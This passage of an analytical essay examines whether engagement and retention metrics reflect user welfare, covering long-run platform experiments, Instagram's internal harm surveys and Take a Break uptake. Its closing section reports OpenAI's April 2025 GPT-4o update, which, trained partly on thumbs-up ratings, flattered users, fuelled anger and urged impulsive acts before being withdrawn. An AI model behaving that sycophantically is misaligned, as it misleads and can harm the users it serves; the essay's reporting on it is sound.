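Li went further and called the increases in reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". The evidence for this claim about users is weaker. Time spent can rise because the videos are better or because it is harder to stop watching. Resharing takes some effort, and Cunningham and colleagues report that such active engagement tends to predict retention better than passive viewing does. But several platforms at their workshop had found that widely shared posts tend to be of lower quality. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows,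 even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

The increase in sessions is better evidence because people usually have to decide to open an app, though a notification or a habit can prompt them. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* mentions the announcement alongside lawsuits alleging that Meta deliberately makes its recommendations addictive to young people. More sessions would be consistent with both Meta's account and the lawsuits'.

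Li also reported that a new tool for adjusting Facebook's recommendations, "Shape Your Feed", had over 80% retention among people who engage with it. These people chose to use the tool and may already have been keener than average, so the figure needs a comparison with similar users who didn't have it.

### The convergence argument

Meta could reply that its success is good for users too. If Instagram served people badly, they would eventually leave, and a company that wants to earn money for decades needs to keep them. On this convergence argument, an operator that maximizes long-run retention will end up serving its users even if it cares only about money.

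The argument that the long run favours users is more cautious than the argument that people must value whatever they use. A defender can admit that people scroll on impulse or fall for clickbait in the short run, as long as those people later notice and act on it.

The argument that the long run favours users works only if people respond to bad service by using it less. Their departure has to cost the operator more than the bad service earned, and the operator has to foresee the loss early enough to change course. Finally, the people who stay have to be well served, because an operator could keep users without doing them much good.

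### How users respond to bad service

Google has good evidence that users learn from bad experiences. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness", in which people who have seen poor ads become less likely to click on any ad.

An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning. If one group sees more advertisements than another, their clicks will differ both because the pages are different and because the people have changed. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed the two groups different versions for months and then gave both the same version. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned.

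But they had to wait until the end for an answer. To follow the learning as it happened, they also picked a new random set of users every day and showed them the new version for that day only. These users saw the same pages as the long-term group but had almost no experience of the new version, so a difference in clicks between the two groups showed how much the long-term group's behaviour had changed.

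Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more or less willing to click on advertisements depending on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. This matters for revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a Google results page has two advertisements and users click on each 3% of the time, giving six clicks per 100 searches. Adding a third advertisement at first raises the total to nine. If users then learn to ignore advertisements and the rate falls to 1.9%, the total drops to 5.7, below the original six.

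Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business. Their interests converged, but the circumstances were favourable. People who were tired of bad advertisements could ignore them without leaving Google, and Google lost the income from the clicks they would have made. An operator that is paid whenever an advertisement appears would lose income later, if at all.

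Sigerson and colleagues list other experiments in which the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than without the change |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout |
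| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | After a month, users viewed about 0.4% more posts | After two years, users were less active |
| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | Users worked harder to refine their searches | Users came back less often |

The Bing experiment supports what Microsoft's researchers had only inferred from the earlier bug. In Facebook's test of quality terms, dropping the terms against clickbait and "ads farms" (pages that exist mainly to show advertisements) had the largest effects. Facebook probably changed its ordinary ranking in other ways during those two years, so the missing terms may not explain the whole difference.

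Facebook's notification test is encouraging because time spent rose after the company sent people fewer notifications. According to the title of Facebook's own account, user satisfaction rose too. Instagram also began sending notifications mainly to people whose behaviour the notifications were likely to change. Meta (2022) reports that it sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

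Most platforms give substantial weight to quality in their rankings, and participants in Cunningham's workshop generally believed that using many kinds of quality score in rankings increases long-run retention. But platforms also use these scores to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, so the practice doesn't prove that quality always increases retention.

### Why the rarity of reversals matters

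The experts in Sigerson's workshop largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. Microsoft had looked for statistically significant effects that later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The experts thought published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting than ordinary results.

They named three kinds of exception, including changes to signals of quality or relevance, as in the four experiments above. Another is "hyper-monetization" in games, where a company raises revenue by charging players heavily and then loses them.

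The remaining exception occurs in some pricing experiments. Suppose a holiday rental site starts charging more for early bookings and less for late ones. In the first week of a test, the rooms available at the last minute are those left over from months of the old prices. After a full season, more rooms will be left over, because the higher early prices will have put some people off booking early. The first week's bookings can therefore mislead the company about how the policy will do.

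If reversals are rare, operators have less reason to worry about short experiments, but this gives only limited support to the convergence argument. According to that argument, a change that serves users badly but raises use at first should eventually lower use, and that reversal would give the operator a reason to undo the change. Reversals may be rare because changes that raise use at first are seldom bad for users, or because bad changes can go on raising use for years, in which case a longer experiment will not expose them. We can't tell which explanation is right from data on use alone.

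In an experiment, the image-sharing site Pinterest added badges, the small marks on an app that show something new is waiting. Daily users rose by 7% at first, and more than a year later the gain was still 2.5%. This gain could mean that the badges alerted people to things they wanted to see, or that they were a nagging distraction people never learned to ignore.

The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete. Operators seldom run long experiments, and the ones they run tend to test their most important changes. They usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, especially if it is obviously bad. Short tests also oversample heavy users and can leave out people who don't visit during the test, including those who already left because they were dissatisfied.

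### Pandora and the price of annoying people

The convergence argument also requires that the operator lose more when users leave than it gained by serving them worse. The best evidence comes from the internet radio service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned some of its listeners to nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements, and each person stayed in the same group throughout.

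By the last month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. About 40% of the decline came from people who stopped listening entirely, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and the rest from people who listened for less time on the days they did listen. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in advertising cut listening by about 0.02% in the first month and about 0.07% by the end, so a one-month experiment would have correctly shown that advertising reduces listening but would have found only about a third of the long-run effect.

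Even the long-run effect was modest. The group with the most advertisements heard 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest heard 2.7, a difference of 84%. In the final month, the first group listened only 4.5% less than the second. We can make a rough estimate of what this meant for Pandora:

$$1.84 \times 0.955 \approx 1.75$$

So Pandora could play about 75% more advertisements in total to the more annoyed group, even though that group listened less. It would not necessarily earn 75% more, because advertisers may pay less for each slot when there are more of them. Goli and colleagues' agreement with Pandora did not let them publish a full cost-benefit analysis, but they suggest that playing more advertisements to everyone might drive away too many listeners.

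Some annoyed listeners also brought in more money by subscribing. Each additional advertisement per hour raised the share of people paying $4.99 a month for the ad-free version by about 0.14 percentage points, and the share who stopped listening by about 0.34 points. Older listeners were twice as likely as the youngest to subscribe in response, while younger ones were more likely to leave. A company in this position can gain by making its free service worse if enough people pay to avoid it.

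A later experiment suggests the gain also appears sooner than the loss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at their new level in less than six months, but listening took more than a year. A company that stopped the experiment after six months would see most of the new subscribers but miss much of the lost listening. The same project used machine learning to decide who should hear more advertisements. Goli and colleagues say this could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, but might reduce consumer welfare.

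### Predicting the long run from short experiments

An operator can't wait two years for the result of every test. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months. Operators therefore use surrogates, which are short-run measures that predict a long-run outcome. Medical researchers likewise judge a cancer drug by tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

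Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. A music service could apply this method.

1. Choose some short-run measures, such as the number of days a listener is active and the number of songs she saves in two weeks.
2. Use the records of past listeners to work out how these measures predict the number of days people are active over the next six months.
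3. Run an A/B test for two weeks and record how much the change affects each measure.
4. Multiply each effect by its predictive weight and add up the results.

In the simplest version, where $\Delta_j$ is the effect on measure $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight, the predicted long-run effect is

$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \beta_j \Delta_j$$

Suppose past records show that each extra active day is associated with 5 more active days over the next six months, and each saved song is associated with 0.5 more. If the new version raises active days by 0.04 and saved songs by 0.2 per listener, the predicted gain over six months is 5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 active days per listener.

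The prediction is correct only if three assumptions hold. The two groups in the test must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The change must affect the long-run outcome only through the chosen measures, which statisticians call surrogacy. And the relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same for people in the test as for people in the past records.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to justify. Suppose the new version gets people to save songs by giving playlists misleading titles, and listeners later lose trust in the service, which makes them active on 0.5 fewer days. The operator predicts a gain of 0.3 days, but the net effect is a loss of 0.2. This is a surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the short-run measure but harms the outcome the measure was supposed to predict.

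The weights can also be wrong because behaviours that occur together in past records may share a hidden cause. Someone with a long train journey may save many songs and keep using the service for years because of the journey, so persuading other people to save songs won't necessarily make them stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead operators to overestimate long-run effects, and that overall engagement can rise while retention falls. Both that paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose ways to correct for hidden causes.

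Operators can avoid some of this by learning the weights from past experiments, where the changes in behaviour had a known cause. But if one group happens to contain keener listeners, it will do better on both the short-run measure and the long-run outcome, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. Operators can reduce this error by randomly splitting each experiment into halves and taking the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other. They also need at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few.

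A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people have a reason to raise it. Suppose that in past experiments, users' activity on day 7 predicted their activity on day 60. A team that wants good results could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the team would have no reason to expect it to still predict activity on day 60.

### How well the predictions have worked

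Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme whose nine-year results they already knew. The method came close to the long-run effect using only employment and related records from the first year and a half. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions with a company's actual revenue over 18 months and found that the effects estimated from each were indistinguishable after the first month.

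*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest published test on an online platform, conducted at Netflix. The researchers took 200 past experiments with recommendation algorithms, containing 1,098 test groups, and used the first 14 days of each experiment to predict the result over 63 days. Their surrogate was the early values of the outcome they were predicting. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

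That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. For every 100 changes that were clear successes after 63 days, Netflix would have launched 65 based on the two-week prediction, along with about 17 others that were not clear successes. None of the changes it would have launched had a significant negative effect after 63 days.

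Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are still worthwhile, because Netflix could make up for the missed successes by running about 50% more tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix later used 123 past tests to evaluate a new proxy metric for launch decisions, and then computed the metric for 257 tests.

"Long-term" in the 200 tests means only nine weeks, while Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average they were supposed to predict, so some agreement was inevitable. The tests are good evidence that Netflix can predict the next two months but weaker evidence about the next two years, and they don't show whether the changes left viewers better off.

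### Chronological feeds as a test of engagement ranking

Experiments with chronological feeds are the main historical evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises use for longer than a few weeks. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit all adopted this kind of ranking after using a chronological feed or some other method. Cunningham and colleagues collect the results of experiments in which platforms switched some users back to a more chronological feed.

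| Experiment | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent was down 3% after 10 days and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent was 20% lower on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent was 10% lower on average over three months |
| Twitter, a group kept on a chronological feed from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts viewed per day, according to a 2022 paper |

Several platforms told the workshop that retention also fell, and that the effects lasted for months or years. In this case, what raised short-term engagement also raised long-term retention.

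We can't attribute all of this to engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and other signals. Those signals may explain why, in 2020, the chronological feed raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more posts that the company considered marginally abusive. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral alternative free of harmful influence.

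The experiments also do not show that people gained from the extra hours. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in wellbeing in their experiment on X.

### Why people stay with a service that serves them poorly

The convergence argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that operators can predict retention from short-run measures, which the Netflix and chronological-feed experiments reasonably support. The second is that retention tracks user welfare, but an operator could predict very accurately who will come back and still know little about whether coming back is good for them.

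Lock-in is one reason for the difference. Suppose a photo-sharing service is worth $v$ to a user, its best rival is worth $w$, and moving her pictures and contacts would cost her $c$. She stays as long as

$$v \geq w - c$$

If a service is worth 10 to a user, its rival is worth 9 and she would lose 4 by switching, the operator can let the service's value fall to 5 before she has a reason to leave. The operator would see perfect retention throughout that decline. If the rival closes and her best alternative is worth only 7, the service's value can fall to 3.

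Being able to leave therefore protects users less when an operator lacks rivals, even if switching would be free and effortless. Competition restores some of that protection, as in the model of rival dating sites. Fear of being left out weakens it, as it did for the students caught in the TikTok trap.

Because of habit, retention can stay high after a product stops benefiting its users, even when there are good alternatives. Goli and colleagues note that music streaming is habit-forming, so past listening affects how much people want to listen now, and they adjust only gradually. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the freedom to leave protects users because their reflective selves decide whether to open the app, so that protection no longer holds if they open it out of habit.

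An operator that cares only about retention also has little reason to improve the service for people who will stay anyway. It does best by concentrating on those close to leaving, as the retention-based ranking did in the simulated dating service. But when lock-in is strong, the people close to leaving are those with the best alternatives, so the operator can end up giving the worst service to the people who depend on it most.

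Operators may not wait for the long run either. Suppose a change adds 3% of a year's revenue in its first year and then costs 1% in every later year. A company that discounts future income by 10% a year should reject it, because it would lose the equivalent of about 9% to gain 3%. A manager judged on the next two years sees a net gain of about 2% and has a reason to approve it.

An operator could test whether retention tracks welfare by measuring both in the same long experiment and checking whether changes that bring people back also make them more satisfied with how they spent their time. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question, but multiple platforms told them privately that at least one of the platform's models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other survey questions did not, and the result depended on the wording and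 on how the platform defined retention.

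## Instagram: company metrics and users' reports compared

Operators publish few of their user surveys, so outsiders can seldom check an operator's measure of success against what its users report. Instagram is an exception. Lawsuits and a former employee have made public several surveys in which its owner, Meta, asked people what had happened to them on the app in the past week. The former employee, Arturo Bejar, led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. Bejar (2023) says in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that when critics pointed to harm on Meta's apps, the company answered with a different measure, called prevalence, which made the harm look far rarer.

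### How a tiny prevalence can affect many people

Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the company's rules. Suppose it is 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and a typical user sees 200 posts a day, which is 1,400 a week. (These numbers are invented.) If rule-breaking posts turn up at random in everyone's feed, the chance that a user sees at least one in a week is

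$$1-(1-p)^n = 1 - 0.9995^{1400} \approx 0.50$$

where $p$ is the prevalence and $n$ is the number of posts she sees. A company could truthfully report that 99.95% of views were free of rule-breaking content in a week when half its users saw some.

| Prevalence | Rule-breaking views per 10,000 | Users who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 13% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.10% | 10 | 75% |

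The views may not be spread at random, though. A thousand such users have 1.4 million views a week, of which 700 are of posts that break the rules. If a recommender sends all 700 to the same 20 people, 2% of users see 35 each and the rest see none. Prevalence is 0.05% in both cases, so an operator can't tell from it whether half its users have a mild problem or a few have a severe one.

### What Meta asked its users

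Meta regularly ran a survey called TRIPS ("Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey") that counted people instead of views. It asked whether they had come across bullying, nudity, false information and other problems. They could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". Meta's researchers included the middle answer because people who remember something bad from last month might otherwise report it as recent.

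In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a more detailed survey, which the company called BEEF, for "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". It reached almost 240,000 users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Meta's slides on the results, made public through a court filing in January 2024, list 22 issues. Each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random, with the same three answer choices as TRIPS. Anyone who reported a recent problem then answered more questions about one such experience, including where on Instagram it happened, what emotions it caused and how long they lasted.

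Of those who took part, 51.6% had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. In an October 2021 email to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar described this figure as the share of users who had had a "bad or harmful experience". "Bad" is fair, but "harmful" is often too strong, because the 22 issues include not only unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm but also a crashing app and the feeling that too few people see one's posts. When the researchers multiplied how many people had experienced each issue by how often, too many advertisements ranked first. However, nobody was asked about all 22 issues, so the share who had experienced any of them must have been higher than 51.6%.

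The results for particular issues are more useful. Bejar's email also contained three figures for users aged 13 to 15, which he later found were too high. In his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), he explains that they were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. According to Meta's slides, that group made up 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds, so multiplying each figure by 0.541 roughly corrects it.

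| Experience in the past week | What the survey asked | Figure in the email | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted advances | "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" | 24.4% | 13% |
| Unfavourable comparison | Whether other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves | 39.4% | About 21% |
| Being bullied | Whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded them, damaged their reputation or contacted them inappropriately | 21.8% | About 12% |

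The 13% is the research team's own revision, and the other two corrections are consistent with the slides' breakdown by sex. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys reported unfavourable comparison, while 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys reported being bullied. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Bejar gave the correction for unwanted advances but only the initial figures for the other two.

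Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because Meta knew the ages of only the 67.5% of participants who finished the survey. People who had reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before giving their age. If they quit the survey more often than other participants, the true rates among teenagers were higher.

The survey could also measure whether Instagram was improving. Meta sent it both to ordinary users and to a holdout group who had not received the wellbeing team's recent changes, with enough people in each to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users were less likely than holdout users to have seen violent images that bothered them or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The researchers found no significant difference on the other issues they compared. A team that wanted to reduce bullying would learn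 more from this comparison than from prevalence, which can fall when the company removes more posts even if users notice no change.

### Experiences that break no rule

Prevalence counts views and the surveys count people, but this explains only part of the gap between them. They also differ in what they count as bad. In his email to Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply but was far from breaking any rule, so it would not have counted towards prevalence.

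Bejar testified that during his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as the most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A measure based on posts may also miss sexual advances because they often come through private messages. In the 2021 survey, people who had received an advance said it came through a private message 68.6% of the time, and 93.8% of advances came from strangers.

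Few of these experiences led to any action by Meta. Bejar told Zuckerberg that about 1% of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Meta took the content down in 2% of those cases. That is about two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. This figure makes Meta look worse than it should, because nobody would expect the company to remove a post in response to a crash or too many advertisements. But counting reports or removals would still miss nearly everything that users consider bad.

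Meta could not sensibly ban everything that upsets someone, such as a friend's holiday photos that make a lonely teenager feel worse. Bejar agreed that removing more content would not solve the problem. He wanted Instagram to let people say why something was unwelcome, and to tell the sender. Prevalence measures how much forbidden content gets past the team that enforces the rules, which is useful to that team but a poor guide to whether teenagers have a safe experience on Instagram, because the rules cover so little of what makes them feel unsafe.

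### Meta's defence of its measures

Meta denies that it ignored the surveys. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) quotes company spokesman Stone, who called it "absurd" to suggest that the surveys conflicted with prevalence and said that the company acts on both. He is right that both can be accurate. They measure different things, so a company that tracked only one would miss information the other provides.

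Stone also objected that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. The 13% is therefore not an estimate for American teenagers, on whose behalf states have since sued Meta, and it may count both clumsy compliments and demands for nude photographs. The lack of a precise definition makes it hard to tell how serious the advances were. It matters less for whether they were unwanted, which the recipients know best.

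The states' complaint is mainly about what Meta told the public. In a filing quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), they accuse the company of promoting prevalence figures while "suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". According to MLex (2026), Meta replies that the states have no proof that anyone was misled and want to punish it for industry-wide problems. It also cites its in-depth research as evidence that it takes young people's safety seriously. But even if every number Meta published was correct, a parent who saw only a low prevalence figure could easily have concluded that few children had bad experiences.

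Bejar says he first tried to get the company to adopt targets based on the harm people experienced. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, he says that such targets disappeared when senior executives reviewed them, and that he wanted the survey partly to persuade those executives. If this is accurate, Meta had a measure of harm but did not use it to set teams' targets.

### The "Take a Break" reminder

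Take a Break, a tool Instagram introduced in December 2021, raised similar questions about what to count. It suggested that people pause after scrolling for a set time. Users had to turn it on themselves. *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021), Meta's blog post announcing the tool, reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

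Almost no teenagers set the reminders. An internal document put use of the tool at 1.8% of teenagers. The states' lawyers produced it in August 2026 at a trial in Oakland, in which four states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* points out that this doesn't contradict the 90% figure. If both figures applied to the same 10,000 teenagers, 180 would have turned the reminders on and at least 162 would have kept them. The 90% figure is evidence that the tool suited the few who chose it, but not that it helped teenagers in general.

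George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the jury even lower numbers. According to *Two teens in a thousand used it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted the features meant to limit excessive use, and that fewer than 0.165% turned on Take a Break and took the break. The 1.8% figure may be higher because it includes teenagers who turned the reminder on but didn't stop scrolling when it appeared.

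Volichenko's team had argued that Instagram should turn the tool on by default for younger teenagers and let them turn it off, but management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*. The core metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products. Stanciuc said staff feared large declines in these metrics, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors.

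This is unusually direct testimony about a conflict between an operator's launch criterion and a feature meant to help users. Teenagers used the optional tool too little for it to reduce Meta's engagement much or help them much. Turning it on by default would have reduced engagement more and helped more teenagers.

Managers feared a large decline even though the reminder did not lock anyone out. It could reduce use substantially only if many teenagers stopped when it appeared or found it annoying enough to use Instagram less. If they stopped, that would suggest they had been merely hooked, by the test that Kleinberg and colleagues propose. But Volichenko described only what managers expected, and the reported testimony gave no figure for the expected loss. It would take an experiment to measure how much use would fall, and a survey of the same teenagers to find out whether they were glad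 of it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He also confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low uptake. But he objected that the lawyers were judging the company by one feature among many. He said there are "no silver bullets" and Meta has to do many things that add up. Late in 2024, Meta made the reminders the default in its new teen accounts, which he said made the early figures "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Meta did this only after the states sued in 2023.

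The later default is a real improvement, and it weakens any claim that Meta would never accept the tradeoff. The early figures are still relevant to the three years before the change, when teenagers had to find and turn on the tool themselves.

### What low uptake shows about users

An operator could interpret the low uptake in its own favour, arguing that if only two teenagers in 1,000 use a tool that limits their scrolling, the rest apparently don't want it. This is the same argument from use, applied to settings instead of videos.

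Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019, under the name Project Daisy, to relieve teenagers' stress about how many likes their posts received, according to the Shorenstein Center. When hiding the counts was optional, only 0.72% of users chose it. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% of users left them hidden, so the other 65% must have turned them back on. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures suggest that fewer than 1% of users would choose to hide the counts, 65% would choose to see them, and about 34% would keep whichever setting was the default.

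| What the user does | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Hides the counts even when they are visible by default | 0.7% |
| Shows the counts even when they are hidden by default | 65% |
| Keeps whichever setting is the default | 34% |

The 0.72% understates the share of people content without like counts by a factor of almost 50. But these figures don't show that users secretly wanted the counts hidden. Among people who changed the setting, far more wanted to see the counts than didn't. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that in 2021 Instagram explained its decision to make hiding optional by saying that hidden counts were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". The numbers support this explanation fairly well.

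The third of users who keep whichever setting they are given may have no preference, may have one too mild to be worth the effort, or may not know that they can choose. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, Grosser counted six taps through menus to hide other people's likes. Grosser was not neutral, having made a browser extension in 2012 that hides such numbers on Facebook, but anyone could check the count. Volichenko likewise said that teenagers had trouble finding Quiet Mode, an Instagram tool that silences notifications at night. Its uptake was 8.7%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. That is low, but it is almost five times the 1.8% for Take a Break, so teenagers did not treat all optional limits alike.

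The design of a tool can change what people do with it even if they are just as willing to use it. When Bejar worked at Facebook, his team and researchers from Yale rewrote the steps that 13- and 14-year-olds followed to report a post, using language that teenagers had helped to choose. In an early version for serious cases, 43% of those who finished the new process contacted a trusted adult, compared with 19% in the old one. Bejar testified that 11% of these teenagers completed the process when it dealt with bullying and harassment, and that 82% completed a later version with more steps. The two rates are hard to compare because the later version covered a wider range of problems. In a randomized comparison in late 2012, the difference was much smaller, with 80% completing the new version and 77% the old.

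The public figures for Take a Break cover only the optional version. To repeat the calculation we did for like counts, we would need to know how many teenagers turned the reminders off after Meta made them the default. Mosseri testified that usage has improved significantly since the early figures, but usage would rise after a change of default even if every teenager dismissed the reminder immediately.

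A fairer test of what users want would have them try each setting for a few weeks and then choose one, with no default and equal effort for either choice. Larry Magid, who advises Meta on safety, did something like this with his own Facebook feed. He told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he had switched to chronological order, found it boring and gone back to the ranked feed. His choice is better evidence of his preferences than years of leaving the default alone would have been, though he is one adult whose feed is mostly benign. Children also raise the question of who should choose. Under Meta's proposed $18 billion settlement, parents would have to approve changes to default time limits, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*.

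### Meta's later evidence on teenagers

Meta had introduced over 30 tools for teenagers and their families by the time the states sued in October 2023, according to a company statement in Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). It has since also changed what teenagers see. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports a benchmark by the firm Alice, in which teenagers on Instagram's default setting encountered 68% less mature content than on a leading competitor's version for teenagers. A stricter setting raised this to 96%. The remaining mature content was milder than what Alice found in films rated for ages 13 and over. Alice also found weaknesses, such as a small number of accounts that regularly posted inappropriate material and escaped the systems meant to keep teenagers away from them.

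In a poll for Meta by Ipsos (2025), 95% of 1,000 American parents of teenagers said the new settings would be helpful, 60% of them "very helpful".

These results are good evidence that Meta has reduced one kind of exposure and that parents approve of its plans. But parents' predictions that a setting will help don't show whether it helped the children who used it. A benchmark of mature content also doesn't measure cruel comments or unwanted messages from strangers. The number of tools is even weaker evidence, since one of them was a reminder that hardly anyone used.

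Meta could respond to the 2021 survey most convincingly by asking 13- to 15-year-olds the same questions again and publishing the results. If, for example, the share reporting unwanted advances had fallen from 13% to 3%, critics would struggle to dismiss the improvement. Meta's researchers planned a second round of the survey for December 2021.

### Evidence that lawyers select

Mosseri complained in court about reporters and lawyers "taking small bits from much larger documents". His complaint is reasonable when a lawyer reads aloud a sentence that the witness can't explain. At the same trial, jurors saw a passage about the company sometimes accepting a fine instead of complying with a regulator. Instagram's director of product design said several times that he didn't remember whether he had written it. Without the rest of the document, an outsider can't tell whether the passage described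 a policy, a complaint or one person's impression.

The objection is weaker for the 2021 survey. The court filing contains an entire slide presentation, including the wording of the questions, the method and results favourable to Meta, such as the improvement on violent images. Some analyses were still in progress, but a reader can check most of what Bejar said about the survey against the presentation and find his mistakes. Admissions are also hard to attribute to selection. Mosseri confirmed under oath, against his company's interest, that Meta had not disclosed how few people used Take a Break.

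Volichenko's testimony falls in between. He worked on the tool and measured its use himself, but he left Meta because he felt that it didn't share his values, and he was reporting other people's reasons for a decision. He also said he had been told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. That statement may have reflected Meta's policy or been a colleague's cynical remark.

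The selection of evidence can also favour the company. Michigan Public reports messages in which Instagram's designers discussed legal advice to limit the data they showed Mosseri, because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known of the exchange, and that it made sense for staff to ensure their information was accurate. But if employees leave awkward findings out of presentations, the surviving documents will understate what the company could have known.

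Documents like these can show what Meta measured, what its staff knew at a given time and what reasons they gave for a decision. The surveys did not compare users with similar teenagers who stayed off Instagram, so they can't show that it left teenagers worse off overall. A few refused proposals also can't show how Meta usually weighs safety against engagement, because it may have approved many other changes that reduced use, and lawyers for the states had no reason to present them. To judge that, an evaluator would need a list of every safety feature that staff proposed over several years, with its expected effects on users and on engagement, and what managers decided.

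## Chatbots judged by approval, use and cost savings

Instagram's surveys revealed problems that the company's usual measures missed, but user feedback can also miss problems. Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and in April 2025 the company used these ratings to help train a new version. Users in a small test liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the launch started because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

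Training a recommender on users' ratings changes which items they see, but training a chatbot on ratings changes what it writes.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the model, GPT-4o. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared the day after the withdrawal began, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. (Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.) *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about training.

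In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In a simple version, the total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, like the sum that ranks posts on X.

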